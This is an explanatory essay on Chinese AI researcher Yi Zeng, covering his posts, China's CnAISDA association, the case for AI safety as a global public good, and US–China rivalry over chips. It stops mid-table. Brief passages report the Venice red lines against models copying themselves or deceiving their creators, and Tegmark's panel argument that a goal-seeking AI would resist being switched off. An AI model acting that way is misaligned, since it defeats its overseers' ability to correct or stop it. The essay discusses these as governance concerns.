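# Yi Zeng on China–West cooperation and AI safety as a global public good

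## Who Yi Zeng is and for whom he speaks

Zeng Yi (曾毅), or Yi Zeng in the Western order of names, is a Chinese artificial intelligence researcher and one of his country's best-known voices abroad on the risks of AI. He is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main network of research institutes, and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). His technical research is on AI that imitates how the brain works. He is not the American-trained researcher of the same name who works on attacks on language models.

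AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through faults, misuse or loss of human control. Much of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. Both governments treat the technology as a field of strategic rivalry, but Zeng wants safety kept out of it.

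In a September 2024 speech to a Beijing seminar, published by his research centre as *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (2024), he argued that no country or region can manage AI safety alone, because AI systems run over connected networks and no country has yet built AI that is certain to be safe. He called for a global framework with the United Nations as its main channel, and for joint research into catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He said the obstacles included "small yard, high fence", the US slogan for guarding a short list of technologies very strictly. The seminar's host, the World Internet Conference (2024), also reported him saying that safety governance is not a contest for international influence, because each country faces risks it cannot fully anticipate.

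### Posts in China

At the Institute of Automation, Zeng directs the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which publishes many of his policy texts. Professors there are not government spokesmen, but they are closer to the state than professors at most Western universities. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe Chinese academics as a main channel for policy ideas and say they often advise senior Party leaders.

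At Beijing-AISI, Zeng speaks for an institution he founded, which opened in September 2024. Its staff study and monitor AI risks, evaluate models and work on safeguards. The institute also says it is building safe foundation models with partners. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises it, according to Beijing Normal University, one of the universities that work with the institute. The university says the institute's purposes include contributing to national strategies and amplifying "China's voice". Singer and colleagues compare the institute to a city-level version of a national AI safety institute, and write that it appears to run safety-relevant evaluations of Chinese models.

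Zeng also sits on the National Governance Committee of New Generation Artificial Intelligence, whose experts advise the Ministry of Science and Technology. In 2021 the committee, chaired by Tsinghua University policy scholar Xue Lan, produced ethical norms that include a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Zeng serves as an expert, but the ministry issues the results. He has a similar seat on the AI ethics sub-committee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee, according to the Responsible AI UK profile *Professor Yi Zeng*. Although neither seat makes him an official, both let him advise officials regularly, which few of the foreign scientists who share his worries can do in their own countries.

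### Posts at the United Nations and its agencies

The clearest case of Zeng speaking as an individual is his membership of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which worked for twelve months from October 2023 on recommendations for international governance and reported in September 2024. Its 39 members served "in their personal capacity", according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. This applied even to the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, who is listed in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. No member cast a government's vote, but members could still have ties to governments, and Zeng's biography on the same list includes his two national committees. Some of his profiles still call him a member, though the body's term has ended.

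His work for UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, is harder to classify because he had two roles in the same process. He was one of 24 experts, whom UNESCO (2020) called independent, appointed to draft a global recommendation on the ethics of AI. Governments then negotiated over the draft before all 193 member states agreed on it in late 2021. His research centre reports in *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022) that Zeng took part in those negotiations "as a representative of China".

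The World Health Organization's director-general appointed an expert group in September 2019 to advise the agency on the ethics and governance of AI in health care. WHO drew the members from ethics, law, digital technology and health ministries. Zeng was one of the experts WHO appointed, and he contributed to the group's June 2021 guidance, as his centre records in *WHO Guidance on Ethics and Governance of AI for Health* (2022).

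At the UN Security Council in July 2023, Zeng spoke as a scientist and warned that AI could cause human extinction. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, gave the government's view and asked for humans to keep the ability to "press the stop button". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that warns of the dangers of superintelligence, quotes both men in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Anyone who cites Zeng as evidence of what Beijing thinks should check in what capacity he was speaking. Even then, his views match the government's only loosely, as he has at times gone further than the official line.

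### CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the closest thing to an official Chinese voice on frontier AI safety. The idea came from abroad. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute, a public body whose technical staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Other governments followed, and in November 2024 ten members opened an international network of such institutes without China. DigiChina, in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), judged that China was absent at least partly because it had no such institute.

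By then, Chinese experts had been working on the gap for some months. Singer and colleagues date the first public enthusiasm to a Beijing conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national institute. In July the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a leadership meeting that sets policy for the next five years, adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision system without specifying the risks. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutes and websites that looked like bids for the national role.

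Zeng was active in this contest. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and opened Beijing-AISI in September. That same month, in a speech at the United Nations, he showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. This is a literal translation of the Chinese name under which CnAISDA appeared five months later, so he probably knew of some version of the plan. Foreign observers had doubts about the network he announced in June. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, pointed out that it had only an English-language website and no close connection to the government.

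No institution won outright, and CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing organisations, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Zeng's own Institute of Automation. Singer and colleagues think this suits the government because it does not have to choose one institution over the others. CnAISDA uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number. Beijing-AISI is not on the list of members, as DigiChina noticed within days, and it is still missing from the list in a July 2026 report by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*. Zeng's place in CnAISDA therefore comes through the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 AI Frontiers article by the team behind the Carnegie study, gives that affiliation when it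 lists him among the leaders.

The association was launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris, according to Singer and colleagues. The organisers' own account, published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance in 2025, gives the day as 11 February, and DigiChina was writing about the association's website five days before that. MIRI mistakenly puts the founding in June 2025, possibly because the Carnegie study it cites for the leaders' names was published that month.

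CnAISDA has a mandate for dialogue but few powers or resources. Its organisers describe it as "representing the Chinese side" in talks with safety institutes elsewhere. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, it brought together more than 70 participants, including delegates from Britain, the United States and Singapore, to discuss how to evaluate frontier models. But it cannot order a company to submit a model or stop a release, and it does not test models itself, though some of its members do. As of October 2025 it had no budget and no dedicated staff, whereas Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and grew to over 100 full-time employees. Its tie to the government is vague, but Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and its main public champion, has said that it has government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic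 planning agency, has publicly confirmed this.

Singer and colleagues are cautious about whether CnAISDA's members influence Beijing. They think the association matters because it gives standing to people who already had access. Their best evidence of an effect is a Politburo study session in April 2025, only the second that the Party's top leaders had devoted to AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, which suggests to them that the association may be shaping the leadership's thinking. But they also conclude that it had not yet changed domestic rules, and that the government backed it mainly to gain a part in global discussions. People worried about catastrophic risk, they find, remain a minority in Chinese AI policy.

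The evidence for influence is mostly timing and shared vocabulary. More of that vocabulary appeared in July 2026, when President Xi Jinping spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI. There is less evidence of practical results. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, before CnAISDA existed. When the association took up a slightly broader version in July 2025, DeepSeek, perhaps the best-known original signatory, was absent.

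The Carnegie study puts Tsinghua at the centre of CnAISDA and, within Tsinghua, gives most of its attention to Fu, Xue and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. It cites Zeng as an example of expertise from outside the university, so whatever influence the group has should not be credited to him. His seat on the national governance committee is better evidence of his own access than his CnAISDA membership.

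### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word translated as "safety" in the names of these bodies is *anquan* (安全), which also means "security" and appears in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. DigiChina adds that balancing security and development is one of Xi's core messages, which helps explain why CnAISDA's name contains both. Safety comes before development in the English name but after it in the Chinese one, and Singer and colleagues suspect that each version suits its audience.

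The ambiguity has practical effects. FlagEval, a testing platform from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has a "safety and values" category. Elmgren and Guest found that it covers whether a model helps with cyberattacks and whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. British and American safety institutes would accept the cyberattack item as part of their work but would not recognise the slander item as safety at all. Elmgren and Guest also cite the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who writes that when the Party asks for AI to be *anquan*, reliable and controllable, it has historically meant national security and sovereign control over the technology more than the technical safety of the systems.

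Zeng used almost the same formula in his September 2024 speech, where he wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". The phrase alone could have either meaning, but the dangers he lists with it make his meaning clear. They include design flaws inside the systems, attacks from outside and possible "catastrophic or existential risks". In April 2026, on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, he said more plainly that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. A joint declaration that endorses "AI safety" without naming the risks deserves more suspicion, because a Chinese and a Western delegation can both sign it while believing it commits them to different duties.

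### What counts as a public good

Economists use "public good" in a narrower sense than people do in everyday speech. A public good is non-rival, which means that one person's use does not leave less for others, and non-excludable, which means that people cannot easily be kept from using it. A street lamp meets both conditions. Someone who walks home by its light leaves just as much for the next person, and the town has no practical way to withhold the light from a resident who has not paid local taxes. A sandwich meets neither condition, while a film on a subscription service meets only the first, since a million people can watch it without using it up but the company can lock out anyone who does not pay.

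A global public good benefits people in all countries, is not diminished by one country's use, and cannot easily be withheld from others. Zeng's colleagues were already using the term when he gave his speech. Xue had led the drafting of a July 2024 report by several Chinese institutions that applied it to AI safety. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, did the same in a statement from Venice that September.

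## The argument that AI safety is a global public good

Zeng signed the Venice statement on AI safety as a global public good, along with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, dates it to 8 September 2024. The signatories argued that loss of human control over advanced AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for everyone. Because the risks are global, they thought it necessary to "recognize AI safety as a global public good".

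They made three proposals, which Gardels reproduced in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting. Under the first proposal, states would agree on emergency preparations and set up an international body to bring their AI safety authorities together. Each state would adopt a minimum set of measures, including a register of models and "tripwires", predefined warning signs that call for a response. The body could later set standards and enforce them, for instance by making market access depend on compliance.

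The second proposal would require developers to show their own governments that a frontier system will not cross red lines, such as copying itself autonomously, deceiving its creators or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. A model below a set level of ability would need only limited testing. Above that level, the developer would submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the chance of harm is low. Engineers already write safety cases in other safety-critical fields. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and monitoring would continue after release.

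The third proposal is for global funds to pay for independent research on safety and verification, which would eventually grow to a third of AI research and development. Verification here means one state checking another's claims about its AI, possibly through mechanisms built into the chips. These proposals would require much more of governments than calling safety a global public good, which they could do without spending anything.

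Zeng himself does not seem to call AI safety a "global public good", in English or in Chinese. The phrase does not appear in his September 2024 speech or in his remarks to the April 2026 panel with Senator Sanders. The UN advisory body on which he sat used it in its final report, but to mean pooled scientific knowledge about AI, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues record in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025). The wording therefore comes from the joint statement, though the reasoning in the speech is Zeng's own.

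### Zeng's reasoning

He gave the speech just before the Venice meeting. The text from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance puts the seminar on 13 September, but the organiser's account, carried in China Daily's *Zeng Yi* (2024), puts it on 3 September and came out on the 6th, so the earlier date must be right. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems run on networks that cross borders, so the systems of different countries are connected.
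2. No country has built AI that is guaranteed to be safe.
3. Countries that lead in AI get its benefits sooner and meet its risks sooner.
4. So international cooperation is the only way to keep AI safe worldwide.

The argument rests mostly on its first two premises, that a system in one country can fail and that the failure can spread. If both are true, people elsewhere depend on precautions they do not control. Zeng's own group has evidence of this connection between countries. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, counted influential open models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that half came from China and a quarter from the United States. Anyone can download such a model, so a flaw in one can turn up in dozens of countries.

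The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. They show that each country has a stake in what the others do, but a country might protect itself in other ways, by blocking foreign systems or putting pressure on whoever builds them. To justify the word "only", Zeng needs to show that such measures would fail. His claim that no country can manage AI safety in isolation is close to the missing premise, but he gives no argument for it.

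The third premise gives the leading countries a selfish reason to take part, since the accidents will happen to them first. It also suggests they will have lessons to pass on.

### Do the leaders meet the risks first?

Zeng cited "research data" for this premise without naming a source. He probably meant the AGILE Index, a comparison of national AI governance that his group had launched seven months earlier. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 countries on 39 indicators, on the principle that a country's governance should match its level of AI development. One indicator is the number of AI incidents, meaning reported cases of harm or risk.

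The team's yearly totals come from a monitor of publicly reported incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It recorded 4,409 incidents in 2023, more than twelve times the figure for 2022. The team used other databases for the breakdown by country. In those databases, the United States accounted for 67% of the incidents involving any of the 14 countries, China for 9.3% and the United Kingdom for 6.5%.

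These figures fit the premise well for the United States and China. An appendix to the index lists 450 important machine learning systems from the 14 countries, 57% of them American and 10% Chinese, close to the two countries' shares of incidents. The fit is poor for countries with smaller shares of incidents. India has 3 of the systems and Canada has 48, yet India's share of incidents (3.7%) is slightly higher than Canada's (3.5%). Japan ranks third in AI patents but has a smaller share of incidents than Brazil, which has none of the important systems.

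Uneven reporting could explain much of this. The databases contain only incidents that somebody made public. A country with a large English-language press and frequent lawsuits will seem to have more incidents than one where failures go unreported, and the Chinese state controls the press. The location of many incidents is also uncertain. The team traced 1,681 of the 4,409 incidents in 2023 to the 14 countries and gave this as 83% of those with an identified origin, so more than half of the year's incidents had no identified origin.

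The American share also depends heavily on the total it is measured against. In the 2025 edition, which covers 40 countries, Zeng and colleagues put it at 31% of all recorded incidents in 2023 and 27% in 2024, when the total roughly doubled. Even 27% is far above the American share of the world's population, about 4%, so the United States probably does have more incidents than most countries, though how many more is unclear. The team wrote in 2024 that the gap needed further investigation, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of 24 countries, still found significant gaps in incident reporting.

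The index lowers a country's score for recorded incidents, which penalises governments that encourage people to report failures. The overall ranking warrants more caution than the incident counts, which come from outside databases. Chinese state research programmes funded the work, and the 2025 edition moved China into first place ahead of the United States, mainly because the US had repealed its 2023 executive order on AI.

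The most frequent incidents in the data concern security, human rights and privacy, whereas Zeng's speech also covers catastrophic and existential risks. Counts of everyday incidents are weak evidence that the leaders in AI would face those risks first too, though this is plausible, since a model has to be built before anyone can lose control of it.

### Can anyone prove an AI safe?

The second premise requires only that no existing AI is guaranteed to be safe, which few people would dispute. Zeng made a stronger claim in April 2026. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he told the panel that "maybe we cannot create a 100% safe AI", called this a scientific fact, and based it on the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing.

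Both men were responding to the mathematician David Hilbert. In the 1920s Hilbert hoped to rest all of mathematics on one set of axioms that would be consistent (free of contradiction), complete (able to settle every statement) and decidable (open to a mechanical test of whether a statement follows). Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and can be listed by a machine, then it is incomplete and cannot prove its own consistency. Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. Zeng summarized the results by saying that completeness, decidability and consistency do not hold. This overstates the result about consistency, since Gödel did not show that mathematics contradicts itself.

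Turing's result carries over to safety. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it would ever take a forbidden action, such as deleting a certain file. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P inside a sealed simulation, where it can do no harm, and then deletes the file if P stops. The new program is safe exactly when P never stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible, so no such checker can exist.

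This rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not rule out proofs about particular systems. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints one word and stops will never delete the file. Engineers can also choose to run only systems they have a proof for.

Turing's limit does not apply to a language model that gives one reply of limited length, because the model performs a fixed calculation on a finite number of possible inputs. The practical difficulty is the number of inputs, which is a 1 followed by 5,000 zeros for a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments and inputs of 1,000 fragments. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to Turing's case, though its builders can still restrict what those programs may do.

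A better reason for doubt is that a proof needs an exact statement of what it is meant to prove. Zeng told the same panel that his institute had found 94 classes of AI safety threat. Harms such as manipulation have no agreed mathematical definition, and any proof about a model would still rest on assumptions about the people and machines around it. These reasons support Zeng's practical advice to get as much safety as possible and not wait for perfection, with no need to appeal to Gödel. The claim about proof also adds little to his case for cooperation, because a mathematical limit would apply to a group of countries as much as to one.

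### Helping the country that does least

In Zeng's argument, safety is close to a weakest-link good, a public good whose level depends mainly on the contributor who does least. In a hypothetical example that is not Zeng's, two countries run AI systems that could cause a disaster for both of them. Over some period, the first country has a 0.99 chance of not causing one and the second has a 0.90 chance, independently of the first. Both countries are safe only if neither causes a disaster, so the chance that both are safe is 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891.

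| Change | Chance that both are safe | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891 | – |
| First country improves to 0.999 | 0.999 × 0.90 = 0.899 | about 0.008 |
| Second country improves to 0.95 | 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.941 | about 0.05 |

The careful country gains about six times as much from the second improvement as from its own. It cannot solve the problem at home, because even perfect safety there would leave the joint chance at 0.90. The gains differ because the less careful country has more room to improve. An improvement of one percentage point in either country raises the joint chance by almost the same amount, so the case for helping the less careful country depends on each point being easier to gain there. That is probably true where nobody has yet taken basic precautions.

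The joint chance also depends on whether the two countries fail independently. If both used the same flawed model, their failures might coincide. In the extreme case, the careful country would fail only when the careless one did, so the joint chance would be 0.90 and extra care by the careful country would add nothing.

The example supports giving test methods, training and safety tools to a country that lags behind, but it doesn't show who should lead the effort or that help is better than pressure. If the first country could keep the second from building its most dangerous systems, and this raised the second's chance to 0.95, the gain would be the same 0.05. An American official who wants to slow Chinese AI could accept the whole table by assuming that China is the careless country, and a Chinese official could do the same with the countries reversed.

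Besides the weakest-link pattern, Blomquist and colleagues describe two others that apply to parts of AI safety. In one, everybody's contributions add up, as when producing and consuming countries together cut the aerosol chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In the other, the best-shot pattern, a single best effort is enough because one breakthrough can serve everyone. Their example is a fundamental advance in formal verification, the mathematical proof that software behaves as specified. A best-shot good requires money and talent in the strongest laboratories, and cooperation matters mainly afterwards, when the result has to spread.

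The weakest-link pattern suits basic monitoring and control better, and many countries are behind on these. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* found that only 5 of the 24 countries had arrangements for mitigating risks and controlling how AI is deployed. But a country without frontier developers is a weak link only for some dangers. Criminals there might misuse a downloaded model, while the risk of losing control of a new superintelligence comes from the few countries that could build one.

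### Which parts of safety pass the two tests

Blomquist and colleagues include researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Two of the Chinese members had also worked on the July 2024 report that used the phrase before Venice. The group is sympathetic to the idea but finds that it fits some parts of AI safety much better than others. They mainly distinguish the result, a world in which AI does not cause disasters, from the means of getting there. The result is non-rival and non-excludable, but the means vary in both respects, as the table shows.

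| Part of AI safety | Does use leave less for others? | Can an owner withhold it? | Could it strengthen a rival's AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from AI disasters | No | No | No |
| Published safety research | No | Not once it is public | Sometimes |
| Shared standards and incident procedures | No | Hardly | Little |
| Unpublished safety techniques | No | Yes | Often |
| Computing power, funds and specialists | Yes | Yes | Yes |

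Published research and shared standards come closest to passing both tests. One laboratory's use of a test procedure does not prevent others from using it, and wider use may improve it. In practice, however, a country needs specialists to apply the procedure, and specialists are scarce.

The last column concerns rivalry. Blomquist and colleagues think that some safety work can be separated fairly cleanly from work that makes AI more capable. Their examples include tools that detect harmful output, testing protocols, documentation standards and shutdown mechanisms. Research on aligning a model with human intentions cannot be separated in this way, because it requires a deep understanding of advanced AI, and a technique that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, including to an army. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can likewise help an overseer catch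 a fault or a developer build a stronger system.

A government may therefore share the first kind of work and hold back the second, even if it agrees that safety is a public good. Companies can also exploit the overlap by presenting advances in capability as safety work, known as safety-washing. Neither the Venice signatories nor Zeng in his speech specified what countries should share and what they may keep, which a working agreement would need to do.

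The phrase also has political drawbacks. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build frontier AI may feel less responsible for it. Blomquist and colleagues raise this concern, and add that developing countries may see safety rules as an obstacle to their growth, as many saw limits on carbon emissions. Zeng's third premise, that the countries ahead in AI are the first to face its risks, helps somewhat with the first problem.

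### Who pays

People who can enjoy a public good without paying for it have a reason to let others pay. This free-rider problem applies to AI companies as well as states, because a company bears the whole cost of a safety measure while much of the benefit goes to others. Rival states also fear that if one spends on safety, the other will spend on getting ahead.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a safety programme costs the country running it 10 and brings a benefit of 6 to each of two countries. If both countries run one, each receives 12 and pays 10, a net gain of 2. If only one pays, it loses 4 and the other gains 6. Each country is better off not paying whatever the other does, so neither pays and both miss the gain of 2.

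One reply is to change the incentives, as the Venice signatories' proposal to tie market access to compliance would do. A country that shirked would lose trade, even though it could not be excluded from the benefits of AI safety. This would work only if compliance could be verified and the governments of large markets were willing to shut out a large offender.

Another reply is to start with national or regional rules. Blomquist and colleagues point out that international rules on nuclear, aviation and food safety grew out of such rules. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, the United States first improved safety at home, and its reforms later contributed to international standards. This approach keeps responsibility clear at each stage, but it is slow. The earlier rules often followed accidents, and a first accident with advanced AI might be too large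 to learn from.

The weakest-link pattern also reduces the temptation to free-ride. In the two-country example, the careless country cannot rely on the other's caution, because its own failures would still bring disaster on itself. But it may do too little, either because it ignores its neighbour's losses or because it thinks winning a race is worth the risk.

The reply that best fits the great powers comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who observed in 1965 that some members of a group gain so much from a public good that they will supply it whatever the others do. He called a group with such a member "privileged". If the programme above brought one country a benefit of 12 instead of 6, that country would come out ahead even if it paid the full 10 alone. The United States or China might be in this position, given how much each would lose in an AI disaster. That would be good for safety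 but would weaken Zeng's conclusion, because a country willing to pay alone can begin without its rival's agreement. Blomquist and colleagues warn, however, that great powers acting separately may push each other into a race and lose part of what they had gained.

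## Rivalry, export controls and mistrust

Zeng told the Beijing seminar in September 2024 that preventing the risks of AI is "not about countries competing for international influence", according to China Daily's *AI risk prevention and safety governance are not about countries competing* (2024). This is wrong as a description of how governments behave. The purposes of Zeng's own institute include amplifying "China's voice", and a government that writes the world's rules for AI helps the companies that already follow them. The remark works better as advice, because a country that cannot foresee its own risks is worse off if it ignores a warning because it came from a rival.

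### Fences and gates

In the same speech, published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, Zeng complained about "small yard and high fence" and "large yard with small gate". Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used the first phrase in 2022 to describe US technology controls. The yard stands for the technologies that the United States keeps from its rivals, and the fence for the strictness of the rules around them. A small yard would leave most trade unrestricted. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay for the Asia Society, that the controls began with a narrow set of technologies and gradually spread to large parts of the semiconductor and advanced computing industries.

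Zeng did not explain the second phrase. It probably means an arrangement with a broad scope, such as rules for all advanced AI, that only a few countries help write. He offered both images as signs that the world lacks "effective and inclusive" governance, so he was criticizing exclusive arrangements for governing AI. Quoting the line as his verdict on chips stretches its meaning.

Export controls are government limits on selling a technology abroad, and the most relevant here are US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Zeng seems to have made no public comment on them in Chinese, and he did not mention chips in the 2024 speech or in his remarks to Senator Sanders's panel. This is a little surprising, because his government objects to the controls loudly and he would risk nothing at home by agreeing. His closest comment came in a November 2025 lecture in Beijing, summarised in Yenching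 Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, where he said that every country should be able to build its own data centres. Chip controls are hard to reconcile with that view, but he was talking mainly about poorer countries and did not make that connection himself.

### A diagnosis of mistrust from 2020

Zeng had written about mistrust before the first chip controls of 2022. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), which he wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and two others, covers East Asia's relations with Europe and North America. The five researchers argued that misunderstandings undermine trust more, and fundamental disagreements less, than people usually suppose.

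In their view, countries with real disagreements can still cooperate on some areas of AI without agreeing on all of them, and they can accept the same practical rule for different reasons. The group gave academics a large role in this cooperation. It recommended translating key documents, alternating major conferences between continents, exchanging doctoral students and young researchers, and drawing up joint research agendas.

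The point about practical rules has held up. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, though their governments share little political philosophy. Zeng still held a similar view in his 2025 lecture, where he warned that global governance was at risk of failure and advised seeking consensus on specific solutions instead of one governance model for everybody.

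The diagnosis itself has held up less well. Translation helps when people have misread each other, but American and Chinese officials now understand each other's aims quite well. The Americans want to keep their lead in AI, and the Chinese want to close the gap. Better translation will not remove that conflict and may make it clearer. Academic contact has also become politically risky, as an American senator found when he invited two Chinese professors to speak.

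### The Sanders panel

Bernie Sanders convened the discussion on Capitol Hill on 29 April 2026. Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal joined him, and Zeng and Xue Lan took part from China. Pekingnology published a transcript.

Zeng warned that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence safe, and he told the panel that the world is not ready for one. He was also worried about present systems. He said that companies encourage people to believe that AI understands them, and that people who believe this will not know when or how it may hurt them. In his view, loss of control depends on whether people hand decisions to AI and whether they can still tell when to step in. Knowing when to step in is getting harder because the systems work so fast.

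Zeng disagreed with Krueger about where this leads. He calls AI a mirror, and said that every class of safety threat his institute had found has a counterpart in human society, because AI systems learn from human data. He thought that if people became kinder to other animals, they might teach a superintelligence to be "super altruistic" towards people. Tegmark argued instead that a sufficiently clever system with almost any goal will resist being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. If Tegmark is right, better human examples would not be enough, since the motive to resist comes from having a goal at all.

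When asked what history teaches about joint action against such threats, Zeng called for independent scientists who speak "from the perspective of science, not from the perspective of benefit". He also called for moving from consensus to action, citing Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty philosopher who taught that knowing and acting are one. Zeng wanted measures that are technically feasible and acceptable to societies. His only example was keeping AI away from decisions about nuclear weapons, and he did not say who should take the next steps.

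Xue called the idea of a race between the two countries inaccurate, because a disruptive invention could change who leads. He spoke instead of a global race to build safe and reliable models. He accepted that the rivalry exists and suggested looking for "safe zones" where both countries have an interest in working together.

### The case against cooperation

Before the event began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports Sanders's reply that if President Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. A *Washington Post* editorial, "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", said that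 Zeng and Xue had argued for involving the United Nations. Zeng does favour UN involvement, but on the panel he mentioned the UN only to recall his 2023 briefing to the Security Council.

Sanders's reply addresses the complaint about foreigners but not Bessent's other claim, that AI safety is most at risk if a country other than the United States writes the world's standard. A standard defines what counts as safe, and the Chinese government counts some things as risks that Americans would not. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime. An American negotiator could reasonably fear that a joint standard would protect the Communist Party from criticism.

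A sceptic can add that promises about AI are hard to check. If both governments agreed not to train models above a certain size, an American company that cheated would face the risk of leaks, lawsuits and a free press, while a Chinese laboratory working with the state would have less to fear. The agreement could then slow the United States more than China, even though its terms were equal.

Export controls appeal to people who reason this way because they require no promise from Beijing. Frontier AI needs large numbers of advanced chips, and a country that cannot get them will fall behind, whatever its intentions. A lead may also help safety, because a developer a year ahead can spend months on testing and still be first.

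Advanced chips have reached China despite the controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 paper from a Washington think tank, describes how Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, adapted its products to the rules of October 2022. Those rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it, left the processing power unchanged, and sold it legally in China as the A800. It made minor design changes to its next chip, the H100, and sold that version as the H800. The US government took a year to close the gap, during which Nvidia's sales to China passed $9 billion, though this figure includes chips for other uses.

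DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models startled investors in January 2025, reported training one of them on H800 chips. CSIS therefore attributes DeepSeek's success partly to flaws in the first export controls, and does not accept it as proof that chips no longer matter. CSIS still wants controls, but says they can at best slow China. Even that depends on stopping large-scale smuggling and keeping the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC from producing a good substitute.

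Controls also give China a reason to make that substitute. Huawei's founder told Xi in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. If they succeed, Washington will lose its leverage, but the ill will from the controls will remain. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues more narrowly that withholding the most advanced chips makes sense for national security but is not enough by itself.

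### What the rivals could share

The reply to the sceptics is that two countries can compete to build more capable AI and still cooperate on keeping it safe. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites a precedent in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. The paper looks for subjects on which the United States and China already think alike.

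They read 44 documents in the original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies and company papers. They marked all 430 passages that dealt with a risk or a way of governing AI, then judged how far the two countries' positions overlapped.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and the public |
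| Moderate | Poor performance in unfamiliar conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
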